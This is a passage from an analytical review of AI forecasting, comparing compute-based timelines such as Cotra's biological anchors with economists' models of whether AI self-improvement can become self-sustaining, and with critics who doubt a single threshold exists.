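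Cotra based her estimate mainly on a study of image classifiers, in which the computation needed for a fixed level of accuracy halved about every 16 months, an improvement of about 1.7-fold a year. She then lowered the rate because she thought researchers could improve faster on a narrow benchmark they can work on directly than on a broad ability nobody has yet achieved. The adjustment was reasonable, but it went in the wrong direction. She acknowledged that she had spent less time on algorithms than on any other main part of the model.

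She and Davidson expected effective compute, with all inputs combined, to grow 3.6-fold a year, but later data showed 10.7-fold growth. Algorithms account for roughly three-quarters of the gap between the two rates on a logarithmic scale. Sceptics of hardware-based forecasting had predicted this kind of failure, in which the hardware trend holds but software makes the date wrong. But software improved faster than the forecasters expected, so its unpredictability gave no reason to assume the threshold was further away.

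The same article reports that when John Crox put Epoch AI's figures into Davidson's model in 2025, the date moved to 2030. However, the new growth rates alone moved it only to late 2034. The rest of the change came from Crox's judgement that AI systems of 2024 could already automate about 2.5 per cent of AI research tasks. The article also observes that 2030 matches current opinion, but this is hardly independent confirmation, since the people who hold that opinion have seen the same data.

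### How much an error matters

The best argument for dating the threshold from hardware is that when compute grows fast, even large errors in the estimate of required computation shift the date only slightly. Suppose effective compute grows 15-fold a year, with a factor of five from hardware and three from software. The hardware factor is somewhat above the estimates given earlier, and the software factor matches Epoch AI's figure for the yearly gain in development efficiency from better training methods and data. A tenfold error in the required computation would then shift the date by log 10 ÷ log 15, or about 0.85 years.

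If growth is only 1.4-fold a year, roughly what cheaper hardware would provide without extra spending or better software, the same mistake shifts the date by 6.8 years. The table compares these cases with the rates from the retrospective. Its last column gives the time needed to grow by twelve orders of magnitude, about the growth required in the 2020 forecast.

| Annual growth in effective compute | Basis | Shift from a tenfold error | Time to grow a trillionfold |
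|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4-fold | Cheaper hardware alone | 6.8 years | 82 years |
| 3.6-fold | Cotra's and Davidson's expectation | 1.8 years | 22 years |
| 10.7-fold | Epoch AI's later figures | 1.0 year | 12 years |
| 15-fold | Hardware fivefold, software threefold | 0.85 years | 10 years |

In this calculation, an error in the growth rate shifts the date far more than a tenfold error in the requirement. Counting from 2020, growth of 3.6-fold a year covers the twelve orders of magnitude by about 2042, and growth of 10.7-fold a year does so by about 2032, ten years earlier. A tenfold error in the requirement shifts the date by less than two years, even at the slower rate.

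Critics noticed this sensitivity early. The blogger Nostalgebraist complained that Cotra's elaborate model depended on one or two inputs. He focused on Moore's law and mentioned her thin evidence on algorithms only in passing. Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, objected that she had used single values for quantities such as algorithmic efficiency instead of ranges that changed over time. Her model gave less than a 10 per cent chance to dates as early as those many forecasters now think most likely. Wider ranges for the growth rates would have raised that figure.

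The argument also assumes that the estimated requirement is not far off. Training GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, took about 10²³ operations, and Cotra's evolutionary anchor was roughly twenty orders of magnitude higher. Growth of 15-fold a year would cover that range in 17 years, while growth of 1.4-fold a year would take 137. Few people think the evolutionary figure is realistic, but it shows that limiting the error to a factor of ten assumes forecasters already know the requirement fairly well.

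Fast growth must also last long enough. If it continues at 15-fold a year for four more years and spending then levels off, cheaper hardware would still contribute a factor of 1.4 a year and better software a factor of three. A requirement 10,000 times what is available today would be met in 3.4 years. A requirement a hundred times larger would take 6.1 years, or almost 13 if software progress stopped when spending levelled off. Underestimating the requirement a hundredfold could therefore make the predicted date too early by less than three years or more than nine, depending on whether software keeps improving after spending levels off.

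### The dispute over the brain

Yudkowsky objects in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* that forecasters can learn almost nothing from the brain about how much computing power they would need to build AI. He divides the problem into three parts: how much computing power is available, how much people know about building AI, and how much computing power they need at any given level of knowledge. Forecasters can graph the available computing power, but knowledge is much harder to measure, and almost nobody knows how the computing power needed depends on it.

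He illustrated this with a joke law, under which the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world falls by one point every 18 months. Even if the law were exactly true, nobody could use it to date the end of the world without knowing today's minimum. People would know only that the danger was growing.

Yudkowsky argued against using the brain to supply the missing starting value, because the same reasoning gives an absurd result when applied to energy. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody concludes that human-level AI will arrive when engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts, because everyone knows that brains and chips use energy in very different ways. He thought they would use computation just as differently, and that comparing their computation seems reasonable only because people know so little about how either uses it.

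Most neurons fire fewer than 200 times a second, so the brain has to do many things in parallel, whereas a chip can carry out billions of steps a second one after another. A fast serial machine can imitate a slow parallel one, but the reverse is not generally possible. Yudkowsky was therefore confident that someone who knew how could build a human-level mind with less computation than a brain uses. He also thought that the computation needed falls every year, because researchers rarely forget what they have learned. On this view, a brain-based estimate is more likely to be too high than too low.

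Yudkowsky did not think that a steady allowance for better algorithms would solve the problem, and he tested Cotra's allowance against past results. Cotra assumed that the required computation halves every two to three years. At that rate, he calculated, researchers with the methods of 2006 should have been able to match any deep-learning result of 2021 with about fifty times as much computation. He found this implausible because in 2006 the field was only beginning to learn how to train networks with many layers. But his example also counts against the specific rate Cotra chose. If algorithms improved threefold each year, the 2006 methods would have needed 14 million times as much computation, a claim that is much harder to dismiss.

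Defenders of the biological anchors reply that the anchors are mainly useful for setting an upper limit. If a very large network trained with known methods would be good enough, then by the time someone can afford it, a developer will have built either that network or something cheaper. A better method would only make the date earlier. The argument is consistent with Yudkowsky's own belief that the requirement falls over time, and it makes the brain estimate informative even if engineers never copy the brain.

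The reply works only if the very large network would be good enough, which Yudkowsky doubted. He suspected that the design behind GPT-3 would stop improving not far beyond that model's level, even with vastly more computation. The large gains since then are evidence against his view, although they came partly from new training methods rather than scale. The reply also makes the forecast less precise. An upper limit in the 2050s is compatible with a threshold in 2028, and a government trying to prepare needs to know which date is more likely.

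He also objected that forecasters always seem to arrive at the same answer. He cited a rule, credited to Charles Platt, that people always predict strong AI thirty years after the date of the forecast. Cotra's median of 32 years fits this fairly well, but Moravec and Kurzweil both looked 22 years ahead, so the rule is loose. A familiar answer is not necessarily wrong, but it is a reason to suspect that some forecasters adjust uncertain inputs until the result seems sensible.

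Yudkowsky also expected a new approach to AI to upset Cotra's calculation. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* argues that none has, because scaling has kept improving AI in roughly predictable ways. It notes that time horizons started to grow faster in 2024, when developers began letting models use much more computation to reason before answering, but it considers this change too small to count as a new approach. That is debatable, because Cotra's model was about the computation used in training, and this method gets more capability from computation used afterwards. Yudkowsky had predicted a new approach only if deep learning did not pay off sooner. In that sense, he was right to expect shorter timelines than Cotra did, even though deep learning itself shortened them.

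Experience has begun to rule out some anchors. Cotra's least demanding version assumed that AI needed to learn only from tasks lasting seconds. Models now complete many tasks that take people hours, yet they have not fully automated AI research, so the article concludes that this version was too low. It also calls a requirement of years unlikely, because people can divide most long projects into shorter pieces. This narrows the range somewhat, mainly from below, because experience cannot rule out a high estimate until AI crosses the threshold.

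Forecasters can also start from today's AI instead of the brain, as Crox did. In Davidson's model, AI that can automate all tasks needs about six orders of magnitude more effective compute than AI that can automate 1 per cent of them. If effective compute grows 10.7-fold a year, that increase would take 5.8 years. Researchers can observe today's AI, so this approach answers part of Yudkowsky's objection. But the six orders of magnitude are still largely Davidson's judgement, based partly on how animal behaviour changes with brain size.

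## The view that returns to research can locate the threshold

Some economists try to locate the threshold without estimating how much computation it requires. They model AI research as a feedback loop, in which better AI speeds up research and more research improves AI, and ask how strong the loop must be to sustain an acceleration. In their models the critical strength is always 1, like the critical value of *k* in Fermi's pile. Forecasters still have to measure how far the loop's strength is from 1, but they don't have to guess the required computation from the human brain.

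The threshold here is self-sustaining acceleration rather than full automation. In a note for METR (2026), Tom Cunningham and Parker Whitfill explain that they and seven other economists modelled self-improvement because METR wants to know whether AI capabilities will accelerate. Because "recursive self-improvement" has many meanings, the nine economists derive a condition for acceleration itself in their joint paper.

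### The condition

Cunningham and colleagues start from a model of innovation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. In this model, researchers find improvements at a rate that depends on how many researchers there are and how advanced the technology already is. For AI, the technology is algorithmic efficiency, *A*. If *L* is the number of researchers, the flow of new improvements, Ȧ, is

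Ȧ = *L*^λ × *A*^φ

Both exponents are elasticities. λ is the percentage by which the flow rises when a laboratory employs 1 per cent more researchers, and it is below 1 if researchers partly duplicate one another's work. φ is the percentage change in the flow when efficiency is already 1 per cent higher. Past improvements can make new ones easier to find, which raises φ, but they also use up the easy ideas, which lowers it.

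Dividing both sides by *A* gives the growth rate of efficiency, *L*^λ × *A*^(φ − 1). With a constant number of researchers, growth slows as *A* rises if φ is below 1, and speeds up if φ is above 1. Studies have found that φ is below 1 for software and AI algorithms, as it is in industries from agriculture to semiconductors.

An acceleration therefore needs help from AI. To include that help, Cunningham and colleagues replace the number of researchers with research effort, *R*, which combines human researchers, AI researchers and the computation for experiments. A gain in efficiency can now increase the flow of improvements in a second way, by making the next model more capable and so adding to research effort.

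Suppose a 1 per cent gain in efficiency raises capability by κ per cent, and a 1 per cent gain in capability raises research effort by ρ per cent. The efficiency gain then raises research effort by ρκ per cent and the flow of improvements by λρκ per cent, on top of the direct effect of φ per cent. Growth accelerates if the flow rises by more than efficiency itself:

φ + λρκ > 1

Subtracting φ from both sides and dividing by 1 − φ gives the condition in the form that the economists try to measure:

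[λ ÷ (1 − φ)] × ρ × κ > 1

The term in brackets is the return to research. ρ is how strongly research effort responds to capability, and κ is how strongly capability responds to algorithmic efficiency. Their product is the strength of the loop.

Suppose a laboratory stops adding researchers and chips when its efficiency is doubling every 7.6 months, or tripling every year. If φ + λρκ is 0.9, progress keeps slowing, and a doubling takes 12 months by the time efficiency has risen a hundredfold. If the sum is exactly 1, a doubling still takes 7.6 months at that point. If it is 1.1, a doubling takes only 4.8 months by then, and later doublings are shorter still.

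A loop below the threshold can still speed up research a great deal. While laboratories keep adding researchers and chips, a loop with a constant strength of 0.5 would eventually make efficiency grow at least twice as fast as without AI's help, by the same formula as for the neutrons in the pile. Once the laboratories stop expanding, progress would slow despite the loop.

### The first calibration

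Nobody can observe λ or φ directly, but if efficiency grows steadily, an analyst can calculate the return to research, λ ÷ (1 − φ), from two growth rates. In the model, the growth rate of efficiency, *g*<sub>A</sub>, changes at the rate λ*g*<sub>R</sub> − (1 − φ)*g*<sub>A</sub>, where *g*<sub>R</sub> is the growth rate of research effort. Under steady growth this expression equals zero, so the return equals *g*<sub>A</sub> ÷ *g*<sub>R</sub>.

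Cunningham and colleagues assume that efficiency triples every year, based on a study of the computation needed for language models' initial training. Research effort is harder to add up. They want to average the growth rates of its parts, weighted by how much laboratories spend on each. This assumes that laboratories spend money where it helps research most. Staff numbers at leading laboratories have grown two- to threefold a year and the stock of AI chips about 3.3-fold. The spending shares are unknown, so they assume that research effort as a whole also triples. The return to research is then ln 3 ÷ ln 3, or 1.

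They measure capability with the ECI, on which each tenfold increase in training computation adds about the same number of points. They estimate κ at 6.5, so one additional point takes roughly 15 per cent more computation, and doubling computation adds about 4.5 points. They assume that better algorithms have the same effect as more computation, since both raise effective compute.

They have almost no evidence on ρ, the response of research effort to capability, so they work out how large it would have to be for the loop to reach the threshold. With a return of 1 and a κ of 6.5, ρ must be at least 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15, which means that one more ECI point must raise research productivity by at least 15 per cent. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 made its research at least 15 per cent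 more productive.

Cunningham and colleagues then roughly estimate the actual gain. In February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its coding agent, Claude Code, it was not clear that AI helped engineers at all. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Anthropic's engineers have since reported that Claude makes them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent per point. Multiplying that by 6.5 gives a loop strength of about 0.59, or 0.56 without rounding. To reach the threshold over the same 16 points, the engineers would have had to become almost 12 times as productive.

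On these numbers, AI progress is not yet self-sustaining, but the margin is small compared with the uncertainty in the inputs. The table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time.

| Assumption changed | Strength of the loop |
|---|---|
| None | 0.56 |
| Efficiency grows tenfold a year instead of threefold | 1.18 |
| AI made engineers twice as productive instead of four times | 0.28 |
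| Engineers' work makes up only a third of research effort | 0.19 |
| Most of the gain came with the last six ECI points | 1.30 |

The tenfold rate is Ho's estimate, which covers the whole process of building a model, not just the initial training. Using it raises the estimated return to research from 1 to 2.1. The result therefore depends on which improvements count as algorithmic progress.

They think the fourfold gain in productivity is very likely an overestimate, because the engineers reported it themselves. A METR survey of technical workers in early 2026 found self-reported gains of only 1.4 to 2 times. Research effort also rises by less than engineers' productivity, because much research spending goes on computation. By one estimate, salaries account for about a third of the cost of developing a model. If a fourfold gain applies only to that third, total research effort rises by a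 factor of 1.6, and each ECI point adds just 3 per cent.

The last row of the table concerns timing. An average over 16 points does not show whether the recent points raised productivity more than the earlier ones. Suppose engineers gained only 20 per cent over the first ten points and the rest over the last six. Each recent point would then have raised productivity by 22 per cent, and the loop would already be past the threshold. These numbers are invented, but Cunningham and colleagues believe the response is growing. They point out that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised research productivity much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2, so they do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

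Spending data could provide an independent estimate of ρ. In the model, ρ equals the share of research spending used to run AI researchers, multiplied by the value of a gain in quality relative to a gain in quantity. Older studies estimate this relative value at between 0.15 and 0.3. At 0.3, a laboratory would have to spend just over half its research budget on running AI to reach the threshold. At 0.15, even spending the whole budget would fall slightly short.

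No laboratory publishes this share, but OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computation used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months. Since a share cannot exceed 100 per cent, it must have been 1 per cent or less at the start of the year.

The calibration also leaves out two feedback loops. In the first, more capable AI earns money that pays for more chips, but this takes longer and depends on hardware. In the second, better software lets a laboratory run more AI researchers on the chips it already has. Cunningham and colleagues think this second effect is weak at present. In a METR test, AI agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model, and their gains levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run. Human contributors could still make the training 1 per cent faster for about $2,500.

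### After full automation

In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) assume that AI has already automated all AI research and that the stock of hardware is fixed, and ask whether progress would then accelerate.

Their measure is *r*, the number of times software doubles when cumulative research doubles. Under steady growth, *r* equals Cunningham and colleagues' return to research. If each doubling of software takes three times as much research as the last, *r* is 0.63. If it takes one and a half times as much, *r* is 1.7.

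A fully automated laboratory that doubles the efficiency of its AI researchers can run twice as many of them on the same chips, which doubles its research effort. In the previous formula, ρ × κ then equals 1, so the strength of the loop equals the return to research. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that ρ × κ is about 0.59 today and that the return is 1. With the same return, a fully automated laboratory would be exactly at the threshold.

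Eth and Davidson collected estimates of *r* from several fields. For image recognition, where Epoch AI compared efficiency gains with the number of researchers, the central estimate was 1.4, with a range of 0.8 to 2.4. The central estimates for other fields were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming (a method for finding the best plan under fixed limits), 1.6 for learning Atari games and similar tasks from less data, and 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles. For algorithms in general, they divided a typical efficiency gain of 28 per cent a year by the growth in the number of programmers, about 7 per cent a year, to get 4. They advise treating this last figure with even more caution than the others.

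They then adjusted for what these studies omit. Techniques applied after the initial training multiply its gains, which might double *r*, and new capabilities that efficiency measures miss might double it again. Their best guess was then about 1 to 4. They lowered it to between 0.5 and 2 because past researchers had a growing supply of chips for experiments, while *r* is meant to describe progress on fixed hardware. Each adjustment is a judgement that could change *r* by a factor of about two, more than the factor of 1.4 between the image-recognition estimate and the threshold.

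Software could improve dramatically even in a fizzle. Each doubling takes 2^(1/*r* − 1) times as long as the one before. If the first takes a month and *r* is 0.7, the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, and software becomes about 30 times better in ten months. If *r* is 3, the next four take 19, 12, 8 and 5 days. Doublings that kept shortening at this rate would reach infinity in finite time, which Ord considers harder to achieve than economists' models suggest. Eth and Davidson expect *r* to fall to zero as software approaches physical limits, but they see no reason for those limits to lie just above the level of the first automated researchers.

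### Two conditions instead of one

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objects to models that treat research effort as a single quantity, because they imply that enough copies of a mediocre researcher can replace an excellent one. In such a model, some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible, so he divides research into many tasks and measures two kinds of progress.

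In his model, capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency is how much work it gets out of each chip on those tasks. A self-sustaining acceleration requires a return above 1 on both. If only efficiency improves, AI finishes its own tasks faster, but the tasks that need humans limit overall progress. If only capability improves, a fixed number of chips has to cover more tasks, and no additional AI labour becomes available.

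The efficiency return is simpler to calculate. Tadepalli estimates that efficiency grows about 2.5-fold a year and research staff at leading laboratories about 2.4-fold. The logarithms of these rates are 0.92 and 0.86, and dividing the first by the second gives a return of 1.07.

For capability, he needs to know how quickly AI takes over research tasks, but nobody has a complete list of them. He uses METR's time horizons instead, assuming that a model can do every task shorter than its horizon and none that is longer. The calculation has four steps:

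1. The 50 per cent time horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023, and Tadepalli attributes 46 per cent of this growth to software.
2. In METR's set of test tasks, the amount of work in long tasks falls off in such a way that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60 per cent of the work that remains for humans.
3. Together, these figures mean that software progress alone cuts the remaining human work by 69 per cent a year.
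4. Research tasks depend on one another, so removing a human bottleneck raises the limit on total output more than proportionally. With Tadepalli's assumption about how well AI labour on one task can make up for missing human labour on another, the capability return is 3.45.

The second step rests on very little data. It describes how work is spread among tasks longer than four hours, and METR has measured human completion times for only 15 such tasks, the longest taking 18.5 hours. Lowering the cut-off to one hour adds 12 tasks and reduces the capability return to 1.37. METR also grades these tasks automatically and gives them a clear scope, which real research often lacks.

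Tadepalli allowed for such problems by giving each input a range, drawing values at random 200,000 times and recalculating the returns each time. In 95 per cent of the draws, the capability return lay between 0.60 and 8.22 and the efficiency return between 0.45 and 2.52. Both exceeded 1 in 49 per cent of the draws. He warns that this last figure is not the probability of an intelligence explosion, because it reflects the ranges he chose to cover the published evidence.

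Both intervals include 1, so the data are compatible with progress either speeding up or dying away. Suppose AI does the research, capability is not the limiting factor, and the first doubling of efficiency takes six months. The next doubling would take 14 months at the bottom of the efficiency interval and less than four at the top. In the middle of the interval, it matters much less whether the return is above or below 1. With a return of 1.07, each doubling is about 4 per cent shorter than the last, and with 0.99 it is about 1 per cent longer, a difference that nobody could detect for years.

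The efficiency return is the lower of the two in 80 per cent of the draws, and most of the uncertainty about it comes from the rate of efficiency progress. Tadepalli averaged four estimates of this rate. The one he trusts most is based on the falling price of answering graduate-level science questions with open models, after allowing for cheaper hardware. Used alone, it would give a return of 1.36. Another, which counts only improvements that help equally at every scale of training, would give 0.10. He calculates that learning the true rate would remove 45 per cent of the uncertainty about whether an acceleration occurs, compared with 24 per cent for learning all the other inputs together.

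The estimate also depends on which research staff are counted. Tadepalli counts people at leading laboratories, but he notes that research and engineering staff across the whole sector grow by only about 23 per cent a year. Dividing by that rate instead would raise the efficiency return to 4.4. Either choice is defensible. Leading laboratories build the most advanced models, but they also use ideas published elsewhere, and some of their growth comes from hiring researchers already working on AI.

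### A loop five to ten times too weak

Ramez Naam, a futurist and science fiction author, is more sceptical. In a September 2026 guest post on the blog Noahpinion, he estimates that the self-improvement loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. If he measures strength in the same way as Cunningham and colleagues' condition, his estimate puts the loop's strength between 0.1 and 0.2. Their figure of 0.59 would need to rise only 1.7-fold to reach the threshold.

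The same theory can produce a gap of this size. Cunningham and colleagues' formula gives 0.19 if the reported productivity gain applies only to the third of research spending that goes on salaries. It gives about 0.14 if AI made engineers 1.4 times as productive, the lower end of METR's survey, over the same 16 points. Naam also distrusts the benchmarks that suggest a stronger loop, because OpenAI's models work unaided on real research tasks for much shorter stretches than METR's tests would imply.

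Naam disagrees with Eth and Davidson mainly about what full automation would achieve. In their model, doubling the number of AI researchers doubles research effort. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, Naam argues that additional agents solve many problems faster but add little to the ability to solve harder ones, and that the gains sometimes stop altogether. Suppose, as an invented example, that doubling the number of agents raises research effort by only 23 per cent, an elasticity of 0.3. A return to research of 1.4 would then produce a loop of 0.42, even with no humans involved.

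This is a serious objection, because the economists measured returns when laboratories were hiring people. Each new researcher brought different training and ideas, whereas copies of one model are likely to share its blind spots. But Naam's evidence comes from current agents and the ways they now work together, and he accepts that the diminishing returns may change. A laboratory can also use efficiency gains to train a better model, as well as to run more copies, and this is how Cunningham and colleagues' loop works.

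Naam stresses diminishing returns at every step. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* describes a model by Luis Garicano and Alex Imas with a similar result, that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. This makes an acceleration less likely. But Eth and Davidson and Tadepalli all assume that ideas get harder to find and still conclude that an acceleration is possible, because growing AI labour may more than compensate.

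### Why the answers differ

The four calculations are less contradictory than they look, partly because they ask different questions.

| Source | Question | Estimate (threshold = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Cunningham and colleagues | Can the loop sustain an acceleration now? | About 0.59 |
| Eth and Davidson | Could it after full automation, with fixed hardware? | 0.5 to 2 |
| Tadepalli | Would it eventually, if recent trends continued? | Efficiency 1.07, capability 3.45 |
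| Naam | How much stronger must the loop become? | 5 to 10 times, or 0.1 to 0.2 |

Cunningham and colleagues measure the loop today, while humans still direct most research. Tadepalli's condition describes the long run, after AI has taken over nearly all tasks, although a small human share always remains in his model. A loop of 0.59 today is therefore compatible with a return of 1.07 later. The only clear disagreement is between Naam on one side and Eth and Davidson on the other, since both sides consider AI that does all the research.

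Cunningham and colleagues also use the word "efficiency" differently from Tadepalli. They mean the efficiency of training, which yields a more capable model as it improves. Tadepalli means the efficiency of running a model, which determines how many AI researchers a laboratory can afford to run. He sees this as the likely bottleneck, while Cunningham and colleagues leave it out of their main calibration. Three of Tadepalli's four estimates still come from training, because data on running costs are scarce.

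Meeting a condition on efficiency also doesn't guarantee faster progress in everything people care about. Cunningham and colleagues think AI may get much better at tasks whose results are easy to check, such as making code run faster, without improving as much at other tasks. The loop could then exceed 1 while progress in the wider economy stayed much the same.

Estimates of the return to research are fairly close together. Tadepalli gives his own figure of 1.07 and lists published central estimates of 0.83 for computer chess, 1.2 and 1.26 for image recognition, and 1.89 for language models. The estimate for language models is the most relevant, and its interval, 1.07 to 3.21, lies entirely above the threshold. But such intervals mainly cover statistical error, not the possibility that the researchers chose the wrong measure of research effort.

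### Measuring returns when growth is not steady

All these estimates of the return rely on the assumption that efficiency has grown at a constant rate. If growth is speeding up, dividing *g*<sub>A</sub> by *g*<sub>R</sub> gives too low a figure, because efficiency has not yet caught up with the recent increase in research. Suppose efficiency and research effort both triple in a year, φ is 0.5, and the growth rate of efficiency is rising by 20 per cent a year. The simple ratio is 1, but the true return is 1.33.

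Analysts err in the other direction if they overlook some of the research effort. Cunningham and colleagues assume that AI labour was still a small part of the total when the data on efficiency were collected, and Tadepalli counts only human researchers. Both approaches were reasonable for the years before coding agents. But suppose running AI takes up 10 per cent of research spending and grows 100-fold in a year, while everything else triples. Research effort as a whole then grows 4.3-fold, and counting all of it lowers the estimated return to research from 1 to 0.76.

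Both errors grow as AI does more of the research. Tadepalli points out that with a fixed number of researchers and fixed computation, steady growth is possible only when the binding return is exactly 1. He can measure returns because, in the past, laboratories kept hiring and AI contributed little. The method therefore becomes less reliable as the loop strengthens toward the threshold, where forecasters need it most. This may already be a problem. The same Noahpinion article quotes METR's guess that AI caused most of a recent acceleration at Anthropic.

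The periods do not match either. Tadepalli's figures for research staff mostly start in late 2022, but three of his four efficiency estimates cover roughly the decade from 2012. A return calculated from these figures compares the results of one group of researchers with the growth of another.

Even accurate measurements would describe only the present. The response of research effort to capability seems to be rising, while the return to research must fall at some point, and may fall early if there are too few chips for experiments. The strength of the loop could therefore rise above 1 and later fall back below it. Cunningham and colleagues think the elasticities will probably change, but that even a temporary acceleration would be notable.

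To put a date on the threshold, forecasters need to know how the strength of the loop changes over time, and so far they have one rough reading. Suppose the strength was 0.30 a year ago and is 0.59 now. If it keeps rising by the same amount each year, it will reach 1 in about 17 months. If both figures are three times too high, because AI speeds up only the third of research that consists of human work, the same calculation gives more than eight years. Information that would help forecasters choose between these dates, such as how laboratories divide their research spending, is mostly confidential.

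## The view that there is no single threshold

Economists who measure returns to research are looking for the point at which a feedback loop becomes self-sustaining. Other writers doubt that this point, if it exists, deserves so much attention. They expect AI to improve through many small gains across many tools, firms and research tasks. In that case, self-improvement would have no single start date, just as international trade has none.

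### Many tools and many firms

Robin Hanson took this side in his 2008 debate with Yudkowsky. He noted that engineers use one tool to improve a second and the second to improve a third, and that sometimes the third helps them improve the first. When the tools in such a cycle are very useful for improving one another, they all improve quickly for a while. Hanson called this a storm of mutual improvement. He thought that nearly all storms soon run out, and he counted at most three in human history that had substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

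Hanson then imagined a company, UberTool, whose founders claim to have found the ideal set of tools for improving one another. They plan to sell almost nothing, use the tools mainly to make them better, and emerge one day ready to take over the world. Hanson asked what evidence would persuade an investor to believe them. He thought that anyone who expected a single AI project to do this should provide the same evidence.

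The closest real case he discussed was Douglas Engelbart, a computing pioneer who set out in 1962 to build tools that would make his own team better at building tools. By 1968 the team could demonstrate the mouse, on-screen windows and linked documents. Other organisations adopted these inventions, and Engelbart's laboratory never outgrew its rivals.

Hanson argued that even very inventive firms gain more from other people's innovations than from their own. Suppose 1,000 firms each find ten improvements a year, and half of these spread through trade or imitation. A firm that trades or imitates ends the year with about 5,000 improvements. An isolated firm has ten, and would have to be 500 times as inventive to keep up. The argument is weaker against a secretive AI laboratory, which can still read everyone else's papers.

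If Hanson is right, no laboratory will get far ahead of the rest, and the gains from better AI will be spread across the economy. In Yudkowsky's version of the threshold view, one project could suddenly leave everyone else behind. Hanson did not predict slow growth, though, and he was the source of Yudkowsky's figure for an economy that doubles every month to a year.

### A slightly worse version comes first

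Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, made a related argument in *Takeoff speeds* (2018). When many people are trying to build something valuable, somebody usually builds a slightly worse version first. Before there is an AI that is great at improving AI, there will be one that is mediocre at it, and before that one that helps only a little. Companies will use each of these as soon as it is worth the money, so AI progress will already be faster by the time the best of them arrives.

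Christiano turned this into a prediction about world output. He defined a slow takeoff as one in which output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. The name is misleading, because doubling in four years requires growth of 19 per cent a year, and the world economy now grows at about 3 per cent. Someone who believes in a sharp threshold would expect output to double within a year before it has doubled over any complete four-year period.

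Christiano's argument depends largely on how useful a slightly worse AI is. Suppose a research project has 100 steps and one mistake ruins it. An AI that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time would complete the project in 37 per cent of attempts, but one that is right 95 per cent of the time would complete it in only 0.6 per cent. A small difference in reliability could therefore look like a threshold. The argument still holds if people can divide the work, because the less reliable AI would complete 20-step projects 36 per cent of the time. Developers would find it worth using for short tasks long before it could handle a whole project.

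### Friction

François Chollet, then an engineer at Google, expected self-improving systems to slow themselves down. In *The implausibility of intelligence explosion* (2017), he pointed out that several such systems already exist and none has improved explosively. Science, for example, produces knowledge and instruments that help scientists make further discoveries. The number of scientists has grown exponentially, yet in Chollet's judgement physics advanced no faster between 1950 and 2000 than between 1900 and 1950.

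Chollet blamed ideas getting harder to find, the longer training that later researchers need, and the difficulty of cooperating in larger groups. A field of ten people has 45 pairs who might need to talk to each other, while a field of 1,000 has 499,500. He also argued that whenever one part of a system improves, another becomes the bottleneck. He concluded that self-improving systems make linear or S-shaped progress in practice, even when the effort going into them grows exponentially.

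In *Lossy self-improvement* (2026), Nathan Lambert, who trains language models, applies similar reasoning to current AI. He accepts that models have become central to building their successors, but he doubts that the self-improvement loop will keep running without losses. He expects progress to look more linear than exponential in hindsight.

One loss arises because the research that AI can automate is narrow. Agents are good at improving a single number, such as a model's error on a test set, but the best human researchers make many ideas work together and balance many goals at once. A model with a lower error is also not always more useful to its users. Lambert remembers similar excitement about automated model design during his doctorate, between 2017 and 2022, and says it never changed his job.

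Like Naam, Lambert expects diminishing returns from running more agents in parallel. A researcher who directs three or four agents gains a lot, but few people could think of 300 useful tasks a day. He illustrates the limit with Amdahl's law, a rule from computer design. If 10 per cent of a project has to go through one person, ten agents sharing the rest can make the project 5.3 times as fast, a hundred can make it 9.2 times as fast, and no number can make it more than ten times as fast.

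Lambert's remaining source of friction is money. Most improvements that AI finds today are local and use less than $1 million of computing a day. He thinks companies are unlikely to hand billions of dollars' worth of research computing to AI systems without people deciding how to use it.

Both writers predict linear progress, but whether progress is linear depends on the scale used to measure it. Ord gives the example of chess programs, whose Elo ratings have risen roughly in a straight line. A gain of 400 Elo points multiplies the odds of beating a fixed opponent by ten, so the same programs have improved exponentially when measured by those odds. The ECI has the same problem, since it rises with the logarithm of computation. Chollet could cite ECI points as evidence of diminishing returns, while his critics could cite what the models can now do.

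### How AI entered AI research

AI researchers adopted AI in stages, much as Christiano expected. From 2021, GitHub's Copilot could suggest the next few lines of code. By 2025, agents such as Claude Code could write and run whole programs. In 2026, researchers began to delegate small projects to agents. Andrej Karpathy's autoresearch, for example, lets agents run their own training experiments to reduce a model's error. Each stage was useful enough for people to adopt it before the next one existed.

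These stages are evidence against the idea that self-improvement begins with one invention. A threshold could still lie ahead, because a feedback loop can be active and growing while still too weak to sustain itself, as in Fermi's pile.

Hanson's record is mixed. He pictured widely shared gains, and many firms did adopt the new tools at about the same time. Willison (2026), a software developer, writes that coding agents took off in 2026 at OpenAI and almost everywhere else. But Lambert sees two or perhaps three companies forming an oligopoly over the best models, which is more concentrated than Hanson's picture. Hanson had also defended Cyc, a project to type common-sense facts into a computer by hand. He was right that AI would need a vast amount of knowledge, but developers supplied it by training general learning systems on text.

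In November 2026, eight months after Lambert's essay, METR concluded that AI development at Anthropic was very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of help from AI, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). This is the hardest evidence for Lambert to explain, because friction had not prevented a large speed-up. However, METR measured the pace by scores on well-specified tests, the tasks on which Lambert expected AI to help most. A single doubling is also compatible with the early part of an S-curve. Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted the most important evidence.

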